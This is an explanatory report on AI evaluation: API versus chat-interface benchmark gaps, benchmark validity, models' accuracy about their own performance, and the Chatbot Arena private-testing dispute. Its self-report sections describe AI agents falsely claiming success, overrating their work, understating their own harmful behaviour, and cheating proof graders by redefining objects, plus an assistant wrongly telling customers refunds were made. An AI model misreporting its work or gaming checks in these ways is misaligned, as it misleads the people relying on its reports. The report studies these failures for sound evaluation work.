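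*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates tools that judge how urgently a patient needs care. For one of these tools, GPT-5.2 served as the assistant, the simulated patient and an automated judge. People also rated the tools' output, which helps, but a simulated patient built on the same model as the assistant may describe symptoms in the way the assistant handles best.

A trial with real people is a better guide to real use than a test score. Syfrah reproduces the registration of a trial in which members of the public get help from either the language model DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers compare the results with each person's first guess to measure what the help added.

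The Oxford percentages are too old to use as estimates for today's assistants. But the underlying weakness may well remain, since ChatGPT Health's advice also depended on how people described their symptoms.

### The same questions through two doors

A model's score can also depend on the interface, even when the questions stay the same. Researchers usually test a model through its API, while most people use a website or an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked the same questions through both. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026, and asked every question five times.

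The researchers took some care to make the comparison fair. They sent each question to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two would not distort the result. They used new accounts, opened a fresh browser for each query and turned off memory and other personal settings. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, which did not allow this, so they asked it not to search. The same program scored both sets of answers.

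All seven systems scored higher through the API than through their chat products, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by 4.5 points on average through the API. The chat products were also slightly less consistent. Two attempts at the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent through the API.

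Differences on some individual benchmarks are much larger than the averages. The largest was on a sycophancy test in which the model is given an account of a personal conflict from each side in turn. The test measures how often the model agrees with whoever is giving the account. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat product. A developer that tested for sycophancy only through the API could seriously underestimate how sycophantic its chat product is.

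The order of the systems changed as well, sometimes within one company's range:

| Benchmark and system | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias): GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias): GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense): Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense): Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The reversals reflect small differences in score. The BBQ sample had 200 questions, so the newer GPT model's lead through the API was fewer than three questions. On MMLU, a large exam-style test, agreement was only 0.11, but all seven systems scored between about 92 and 96 percent. Systems that close together might well change places on a second run through the API. The average gap is stronger evidence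 because it is in the same direction for every system.

The cause of the gap is still uncertain. The most obvious possible cause is the system prompt, which a chat product adds and a plain API request lacks. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of these prompts to their API requests. The answers became about as inconsistent as those of the chat products, but the typical gap in accuracy hardly changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count differences in either direction. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing how randomly the model picks its words did not significantly change accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight trials.

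That leaves parts of the product that outsiders cannot see, such as how the company routes requests and what it does to an answer before showing it. The company may also serve a different version of the model in the chat product, which the researchers could not rule out. In either case, the API score does not describe the product a buyer will use. The gap favours anyone who publishes API scores, although the study offers no evidence that developers create it on purpose. Few outsiders can check, since companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their chat products.

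### What the benchmarks measure

The interface study used established benchmarks. Other research suggests that many of these are a poor guide to everyday use, even before accounting for the effects of real users or products. This problem is separate from errors in individual questions.

One reason is that benchmarks seldom contain the work people bring to an assistant. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer somebody's question. Another 28.5 percent used only tasks that researchers had constructed for the test. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers claimed, and 31.2 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses more recent tests of agents.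 The reviewers' judgements are also somewhat subjective, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

A benchmark's name can also be misleading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that tests that measure the same quality should rank models in roughly the same order, and that tests of different qualities should agree less. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the remaining 48.

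Safety tests often failed the first half of this check. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, frequently produced unrelated or even opposite rankings. Ability tests failed the second half, since a "reasoning" benchmark often agreed with a "knowledge" benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

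BBQ is a good example because developers use it widely. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, and that it is often the only measure of bias in a commercial release. The "social bias" scores in the interface study are also BBQ accuracy, so they may reflect reasoning as much as bias.

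Safety tests can give conflicting results without being bad tests. "Bias" covers many kinds of behaviour, and a model can be fair in one way and unfair in another. But a company that reports a single bias score without explanation tells its customers very little.

Some risks are missing from the usual benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most powerful models to assess. They found no questions about self-replication, self-improvement, evading human oversight or automating AI research, and only five about autonomy. More than 100,000 questions tested a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as fact.

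Other writers have repeated the count less carefully. Caban describes the zeros as applying "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues examined only six benchmarks, deliberately leaving out tests of coding and mathematics, and MMLU and BBQ supplied almost 90 percent of the questions. They also acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that developers commission specialised tests from outside organisations, often confidentially. Their result supports only the narrower claim that a developer can't show that it complies with the code by citing its scores on a few famous benchmarks.

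The large number for hallucination should be read with the same caution. A language model sorted the questions and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597, but the category was very broad. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, which were included because a wrong answer is a false statement. The researchers note that such questions don't test for hallucination in long conversations or in medical advice. Good scores on tens of thousands of them therefore might not show how a model would handle the Oxford scenarios.

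### When a score does carry over

Benchmark scores are still worth something, and the same studies give some idea of when to trust them.

Large differences between systems tend to remain when testing moves from the API to chat products. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many fields, the seven systems in the interface study scored between about 12 and 63 percent, and their order was almost the same in both settings, with an agreement of 0.96. A shift of a few points can't reorder systems that are so far apart. But many well-known benchmarks no longer separate the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had this problem to a high or very high degree.

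Scores are also reasonable evidence of general ability. Tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly rank models in a similar order, and Desai and colleagues found similar results for models released before and after October 2024. A buyer can conclude that a high-scoring model is probably capable, without assuming it has the skill named in the benchmark's title.

Some benchmarks do measure what they claim to. OR-Bench tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Its rankings were much closer to those of other tests for excessive refusal than to those of reasoning or knowledge tests. The failure is narrow and visible in a single answer, which helps the test closely resemble the experience of a user whose harmless question gets refused.

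The Oxford results fit this pattern too. The models did well both on medical exams and at naming conditions from a complete written case, because the two tasks are much alike. Their scores stopped being informative when a person had to supply the facts and choose among the suggestions. Medical training does not remove this difficulty. In a study the Oxford researchers cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Test scores should predict real performance best when the product does the same task as the test and nobody has to interpret the result, as when software sorts incoming messages by subject.

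The furniture shop's 200 old tickets are more realistic than cases written by doctors because they contain customers' own words, which may be incomplete or confused. But they can't show how customers would answer the assistant's follow-up questions or whether they would misunderstand its replies. To test that, the manager would need people to play the customers, with the assistant running in the product she intends to buy. This need not be expensive. The fees for the 1,298 people in the Oxford trial, at £2.25 each, came to about £2,900.

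## Asking the system: how accurate models are about their own performance

Asking an assistant how well it performs costs even less than paying people to pose as customers. People already rely on the answers, such as when a coding agent reports that it has finished a job. How much they should rely on an answer depends partly on the question, because different questions need different checks.

### Three questions and how to check the answers

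The question "Did you succeed at this task?" has one right answer, which a reviewer can find by inspecting the result. In the furniture shop example, the reviewer would check the payment record to see whether the refund mentioned in the message was made.

Answers to "How likely are you to succeed?" are harder to check, because a single outcome can't prove a probability wrong. An assistant that estimates an 80 percent chance of success and then fails may still have estimated correctly, since that estimate allows for failure one time in five. The reviewer has to collect many estimates and compare them with how often the assistant succeeded. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks it gives an 80 percent chance, and likewise for other figures.

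The question "How do you usually behave?" is about a rate, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. To measure that rate, the reviewer has to put the model in that situation many times and count how often it changes its answer.

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 18 models to estimate what share of questions it would answer correctly in each of 20 MMLU subjects, then compared the estimates with its results. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 60.6 percent correctly, and its estimates were on average 25 percentage points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 92.8 percent correctly, but its estimates were on average 68 points too low. A buyer who relied on the models' own estimates, roughly 86 percent for Qwen and 25 percent for DeepSeek, would have chosen the much weaker model.

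Good calibration on average isn't enough for every purpose. If the shop's assistant estimated 89.5 percent for each of the 200 tickets in the random draw, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the manager couldn't use the estimates to decide which tickets to pass to staff. Similarly, GPT-5.4's estimates in the study by Yin and colleagues were less than one point too high on average but off by about 20 points in individual subjects. Much of that error may be measurement noise, because each session had only 50 questions spread over the subjects, so a subject's measured accuracy was often based on two or three answers.

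A high rate of agreement between a model's reports and its results can also mean very little. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give the example of a model whose answers change under only 5 percent of edits to its prompts. If the model always predicts "no change", it will be right 95 percent of the time without knowing how it responds to any particular edit. They therefore give models credit only for predicting better than a simple rule that uses just the overall rate. Current models beat this rule on many kinds of question but were far from perfect.

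### What models report about their usual behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether a model's description of its behaviour is really about that model. The nine evaluations covered sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour. The 12 model entries came from six companies and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without extra reasoning.

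The researchers divided each evaluation into situations and measured a rate for each. In the sycophancy test, for example, each situation was an MMLU subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

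| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, with its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
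| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions (average) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 |

The models' answers were almost useless when they had only a description to go on, partly because some models gave the same answer for every situation. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would give way to pushback 0 percent of the time in every subject. A constant prediction can't rank the situations, so it scores zero.

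The exact questions helped, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Noise in the measured rates doesn't explain the shortfall, because the typical result was 27 percent of what a perfect predictor could have achieved with the same noisy data.

The models also had no clear advantage in predicting themselves. They did about as well when the question was about AI agents in general, and the small difference in the table is within the margin of error. The comparison with other models' answers isn't quite fair, because those answers are averaged over several models, which removes some of the random error. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a fairer comparison, in which each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. If the models had special knowledge of themselves, the difference should have been much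 larger.

Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so there is almost nothing specific to each model to predict in that area. But on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to 97 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and the models still predicted their own performance poorly. The agents saw only the start of each task in those tests, which makes prediction harder.

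Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error allows for a small improvement. The most likely explanation is that models have learned from their training text how AI assistants tend to behave, and repeat that when asked about themselves.

The wording of the question did affect how flattering the answer was. On the six evaluations where a higher rate means more harmful behaviour, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was nine points when they were shown the exact questions. Models also gave themselves higher scores than other agents on a test of ability, so the difference isn't just a tendency to give themselves low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the parts they planned in advance. But their planned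 comparison with measured behaviour also found flattering answers, with models understating their own harmful behaviour by 19 points on average and by 42 on a test of misuse under pressure.

A model can be very wrong about its own behavior even when asked about a single prompt. Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a programming exercise and asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of common built-in functions. The model answered 92 percent. Only one of its five attempts called any of them. The sample is small, but if the real rate were 92 percent, a result this low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five attempts. Zeng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

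### Programs with hidden tests

A model that has just finished a task can judge its performance from more than a general idea of AI assistants. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies how well agents keep track of time, but it also reports preliminary experiments in which agents were asked to score their own work. The tasks came from ProgramBench, which gives an agent a finished program and its documentation and requires it to write a new version from scratch. Hidden tests then measure how much of the original's behaviour the new version reproduces.

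Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65.1 and 60.5 percent of the tests on average, and both overrated their results by about 20 percentage points. The scores they gave themselves had little relation to how well they had done on each task, and were often around 80 even for programs that failed most of the tests.

The later models erred in different directions. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, giving itself a score in the mid-90s on several runs when the program had passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, usually by more than ten points. On two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7 percent, it gave itself 86. Both models scored badly on php-src, the source code of the programming language PHP. They indicated that the work had gone poorly, but estimated their scores at about 70 percent when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

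The comparison between older and newer models is rough because the two pairs got different instructions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to give a score from their "own sense of effort" before they stopped, while the newer pair got the question "How well did you do?" in a separate message afterwards. Neither wording defined the score as the percentage of hidden tests passed, so a model that gave a nearly perfect program 86 may have been using a different standard rather than misjudging the program. A different standard can hardly explain a score of 95 for a program that failed most of its tests.

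### Proofs with a checker

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) found very different results with mathematical proofs. Nine models each attempted 341 tasks in Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step of a proof. At the end of each run, the agent reported whether it had solved the task. Of the 2,969 reports on record, 2,959 agreed with the grader, and the other ten were false claims of success.

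Easy tasks don't explain the high rate of agreement. The models failed in 1,369 of the 3,069 runs, so an agent that always reported success would have been right only 55 percent of the time. A hundred runs have no final report, almost all of them from Claude Fable 5. Even if all of those runs failed, the models reported success in fewer than 1 percent of the other failed runs.

Three of the models appear in both experiments:

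| Model | Proofs: reports that agreed with the grader | Programs: the model's score for its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 341 of 341 | About 20 points too high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 340 of 341 | Too high |
| Claude Opus 5 | 341 of 341 | Mostly too low |

The difference between the two experiments must therefore come from the tasks, the questions or the evidence the agents had when they answered, not from the models' general honesty or self-knowledge.

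### Does the checker explain the difference?

The agents in the proof experiment could check their work before they reported. One tool let them try out pieces of Lean code, and another compiled the whole solution and listed any errors. In 432 repeat runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents used the second tool every time and both tools more than 99 percent of the time. An agent that reported "solved" had usually just compiled its proof successfully.

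The official grader ran afterwards and was stricter. It copied the agent's files into a fresh workspace and checked that the agent had proved the original statement, had not changed the fixed definitions and had used only permitted assumptions. Arnal and colleagues added these controls because many models try to cheat, for example by redefining a mathematical object to make the task trivial. A proof can therefore compile for the agent but fail the grader's checks. This could explain the ten wrong reports, although Arnal and colleagues don't give the causes.

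In ProgramBench, the agents had a weaker check. They could run the original program and compare its output with their own version's, but only on inputs they thought to try. The hidden tests covered other inputs too. An agent that forgets a feature will probably also forget to test it, so its own tests may all pass.

The form of the question also matters, because an agent can more easily judge whether it has solved a problem than score its work from 0 to 100. If an agent gives itself 90 for a program that scores 70, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko count an error of 20 points. If they had asked only whether the program was perfect, the agent would have correctly answered no.

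A direct test would be to remove the Lean tools and check whether the reports became less accurate. Arnal and colleagues did remove the tools on 72 of the tasks, to see how much they helped. Without either way of running Lean code, Sol solved four tasks instead of 43 or 44, and Gemini solved one instead of 36 to 38. The agents needed the checker to find most of their proofs. But Arnal and colleagues published no figures on how accurate the agents' reports were in those runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the checker also made the reports accurate.

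In the closest controlled test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 23 finished tasks had taken. With the session record available, Sol's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other signs of time from the record, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra grew to about 2.6. The runs and models were the same, so the loss of evidence caused the decline. However, the stripped record also lacked some of the models' reasoning, and most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 or less for all three agents.

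The best explanation for the accurate proof reports is therefore that the model had a checker available, but nobody has yet tested this directly on reports of success. The programming results also show that an agent's check has to cover what the grader will look at.

An agent that accurately reports what it has done may still misjudge what it could do with more work. Arnal and colleagues required agents to keep working if they reported failure before using a tenth of their budget. This happened in 835 runs, 118 of which ended in a valid proof. GPT-6 Astra gave up early on 13 tasks and then solved 12 of them. The early reports were correct, since the proofs were unfinished, but anyone who took them to mean that the model couldn't solve the problem would have been wrong in about one case in seven.

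### What feedback and training can improve

In ordinary use, an assistant rarely gets feedback as good as a proof checker's. Users often don't react to its answers, and when they do, they are sometimes wrong. Yin and colleagues studied this with simulated users who confirmed or corrected only some of a model's answers. After each session of 50 questions, the model read the record and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

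With the record, 15 of the 18 models gave estimates that were further from the measured results than those they had given without it. GLM-5's average error, for example, rose from about 10 points to 43. The models had no trouble reporting numbers. When the researchers gave them the correct percentages and asked them to report these, all 18 did so exactly.

Correct and complete feedback gave much better results in a separate experiment with three models. With a correct verdict on each of 398 questions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimated their accuracy to within about one point on average, while Qwen2.5-7B was still off by more than 16. When the researchers reversed 30 percent of the verdicts at random, the errors of the two stronger models grew to 28 and 24 points.

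Arithmetic explains most of that damage. If a model is right 93 percent of the time and 30 percent of the verdicts are wrong, users approve 70 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its incorrect ones, or about 67 percent overall. A model that judges its accuracy by these verdicts, without correcting for the errors, will underrate itself by 26 points. For a model that is right 60 percent of the time, approval falls only to 54 percent. This may be why the faulty verdicts did not hurt Qwen2.5-7B, whose estimates of its own accuracy came slightly closer to the truth.

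When the researchers used a program to count the verdicts, missing feedback caused more error than wrong feedback. Correcting every wrong verdict reduced the average error from about 15 points to 11, and supplying the missing ones removed the rest. A company that wants its assistant to keep an accurate record of its own performance would therefore benefit from checking a random sample of results, including those customers did not comment on.

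Developers can also train a model to predict its own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues did this with questions such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, how confident the model had been, and which of three edits was most likely to change its answer. They checked the model's replies against its actual behaviour and rewarded the accurate ones. Overall accuracy improved in three families of open models, with some improvement on kinds of question left out of the training. A better general understanding of language models could have the same effect, so Zeng and colleagues don't take the improvement as evidence that the models gained special access to their own workings.

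Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Zeng and colleagues mostly took their correct answers from the model before training, on the assumption that its behaviour would change little. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the behaviour did change, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. The improvement in prediction was also narrow, as training a model on how often it does something in a given kind of situation did not help it predict its behaviour on specific questions.

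An assistant's record has the same weakness even without such training. Product updates like those at OpenAI and Anthropic can make the record outdated, and a model that repeats it accurately will then give the wrong answer.

### When a self-report is usable evidence

A reviewer can use an assistant's report of success when the assistant could check the result, the check covered what the reviewer cares about, and somebody has measured how often such reports are wrong. That measurement should include the share of failures reported as successes, since an assistant that usually succeeds can have accurate reports overall and still misreport many of its failures. In the furniture shop's random draw, the assistant failed on 21 of 200 tickets and wrongly told nine of those customers that a refund was on its way. If it admitted the other 12 failures, its reports would match the payment system's records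 95.5 percent of the time, but it would have reported success in 43 percent of its failures.

The manager could have the assistant look up each refund in the payment system before telling the customer anything, and keep a record of the lookup. Staff could then rely on the record instead of what the assistant says. She would need many failures to tell whether the change had worked. If the assistant made no false claims in 21 failures, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as 13 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 percent, she would need about 300 failures without a false claim.

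Confidence figures can be useful even when they are badly calibrated, as long as higher figures go with more successes. If the assistant succeeds on 70 percent of the tickets it rates at 90, the manager can read 90 as 70. She can't make this kind of correction when the figures are nearly unrelated to the results, as with the scores that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave their own programs.

A model's account of how it usually behaves is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. An answer such as "I would never do that" shouldn't reassure anyone, because the same model might well predict that other AI agents would do it. Where nobody can test the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using measurements from a similar model, or asking what AI agents in general would do, which gives about the same information with less bias in the model's favour.

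Goodhart's law applies to self-reports too. In the proof experiment, nobody paid or trained the agents according to what they reported. If the shop pays its vendor according to the assistant's reports, the manager will have to measure the accuracy of those reports again.

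## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing which score to publish

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on reports from a model or its developer can use a public leaderboard. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. Arena, a company that grew out of the project and was called LMArena until early 2026, now runs it. Members of the public write the prompts and judge the answers, so developers control neither. But a developer can test many versions of a model there privately and release the one that does best. This practice drew wide attention in April 2025, after Meta launched Llama 4.

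### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. The votes measure preference, and people don't always prefer the answer that serves them best, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a positive number, π, for its strength. The probability that model A beats model B is:

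P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The leaderboard shows them on a chess-style scale, where the gap between two ratings is 400 × log₁₀(π_A / π_B). A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, with no ties, and A wins 640. The best estimate is that A is 640/360, or 1.78, times as strong as B, which puts A 100 points ahead. If B leads a third model, C, by another 100 points, A should beat C in 76 percent of their battles, even if the two have never met.

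After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's rating has a 95 percent margin of error of about 22 points either way, which falls to about 12 points after 3,000 votes.

### Two versions of Maverick

Llama 4 is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In early April 2025, one of them, Maverick, rose to second place on the leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a variant "optimized for conversationality" but released a different version to the public, which probably explains the discrepancy.

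The operators published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles and said they would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised to suit human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also promised to tighten their rules. Meta defended itself publicly by saying that it experiments with many custom variants and had tuned this one for chat. The press soon reported that the downloadable version ranked about 32nd.

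Chatbot Arena's operators shared the responsibility. They later wrote that they had always published results only for publicly available models, but they had ranked one that the public couldn't get.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

At the end of that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined data from several sources, covering about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles.

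To count private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the unreleased models that appeared in them. They found 27 from Meta, all in March, and ten from Google. Arena's leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The records include the models' answers about their own identity, so the attributions may depend partly on those answers.

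Models also appeared in battles at very different rates. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 percent. More battles make a model's rating more precise but don't in themselves raise it. They also give the developer more data, because a company that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

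This data is useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of Arena data in its training set. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

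| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the exam-style test, fell slightly. The copies had become better at answering Arena prompts, or at writing answers the judge rated highly, without gaining general knowledge. But the researchers did not train a copy on ordinary chat data from another source, so some of the improvement might have come from training on any chat data.

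Singh and colleagues also found that the operators had stopped using 205 models in battles without announcing it, while the official list of retired models had 47. The operators had retired about 88 percent of open-weight models and 80 percent of proprietary ones, a much smaller difference than the one in data between the two groups. Removal can still distort the ratings, because Bradley-Terry assumes that contest conditions stay the same. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was removed before this rise would keep a rating based mostly on English.

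### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

A model's measured rating is its true rating plus an error that depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. For a single model, the error averages zero. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and releases the one with the highest rating, the released model is no better than the others, but its rating has the most favorable error. The chance that none of the 27 errors is positive is one in 2²⁷, or about one in 134 million.

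We can calculate the size of the effect using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one error is less than z standard deviations above zero. The chance that all 27 errors are below z is then Φ(z)²⁷. This equals one half when z is 1.95, so the largest error exceeds 1.95 standard deviations half the time. On average, it is 2.0 standard deviations.

After n votes against equally strong opponents, a model's rating has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

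| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best, in standard deviations | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An extra 22 points would hardly matter to a user, since a model with a true lead of that size wins only about 53 percent of its battles. But on a crowded leaderboard, 22 points can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

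Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose that the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each variant gets 1,000 votes. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, and the best should score about 46 points above the average variant. Chance accounts for 11²/(20² + 11²), or 23 percent, of that lead, which is about 11 points. The other 35 points reflect voters' real preference for that variant.

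New votes will remove the 11 points but not the 35. A rival that has an equally good family of models but must choose one without any votes would, on average, get neither.

### The operators' rebuttal

The operators answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They promised some changes but disputed most of the main claims.

One dispute was over how much private testing inflates scores. In the study's simulation, it raised the best score by about 100 points. The operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. In the operators' own simulation, which started from real Arena data, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each added about 11 points. That is close to the 14 points in the table above,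 which ignores ties, so the operators are right about how much chance alone can add.

In the revised version of their paper, Singh and colleagues simulate battles and calculate ratings from them with the Bradley-Terry model. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary in the paper still gives 100 points from ten variants. For a 50-point gain, the variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times what chance produces after 3,000 votes. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from differences in quality that the researchers assumed between the variants.

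The operators don't regard such gains as a problem. They argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any sizeable increase must come from a real improvement. This is a good defence of private testing as a service to developers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ranking, which readers use to compare companies. Singh and colleagues point out that a weaker family of models with many attempts can finish above a stronger one with a single attempt.

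The two sides also interpret the Aya-Vision test differently. LMArena says the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise, and it complains that the study left the margins out. The revised paper includes them, and they do overlap. The 17-point gap is about what chance would produce between two copies of one model. But the researchers had called the gap a benefit of submitting twice, not a difference in quality, and a developer that can discard the lower score does get that benefit.

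LMArena also argues that votes from new visitors soon remove the inflation. They do over time, but a launch gets most of its publicity in the first days. If a variant leaves private testing with 1,000 votes and 22 extra points, about seven points of inflation will remain after the leaderboard adds 2,000 new votes to the original ones.

The operators say that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. By their count, which includes image models, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is a strong reply to the charge of favouritism. The operators also say their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same response they promised to state "explicitly" in future that everyone could test multiple variants. A small laboratory could easily have read the old policy without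 realising that it could test more than one.

LMArena had better arguments about some of the figures. It objected to the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. In the revised paper, fully open-source models have 8.9 percent of the data and open-weight models 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent. LMArena also points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes, so the training experiment doesn't prove that Arena data would double a model's win rate in the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with the Arena's, but that agreement was measured across different models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

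In an early reply, the operators wrote that their policy prevented providers from simply reporting their highest score, because the leaderboard shows only the model a provider releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a provider can wait for the scores before deciding which model to release. He asked for a footnote to each top score giving the number of variants tested and their results.

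### The rules in 2026

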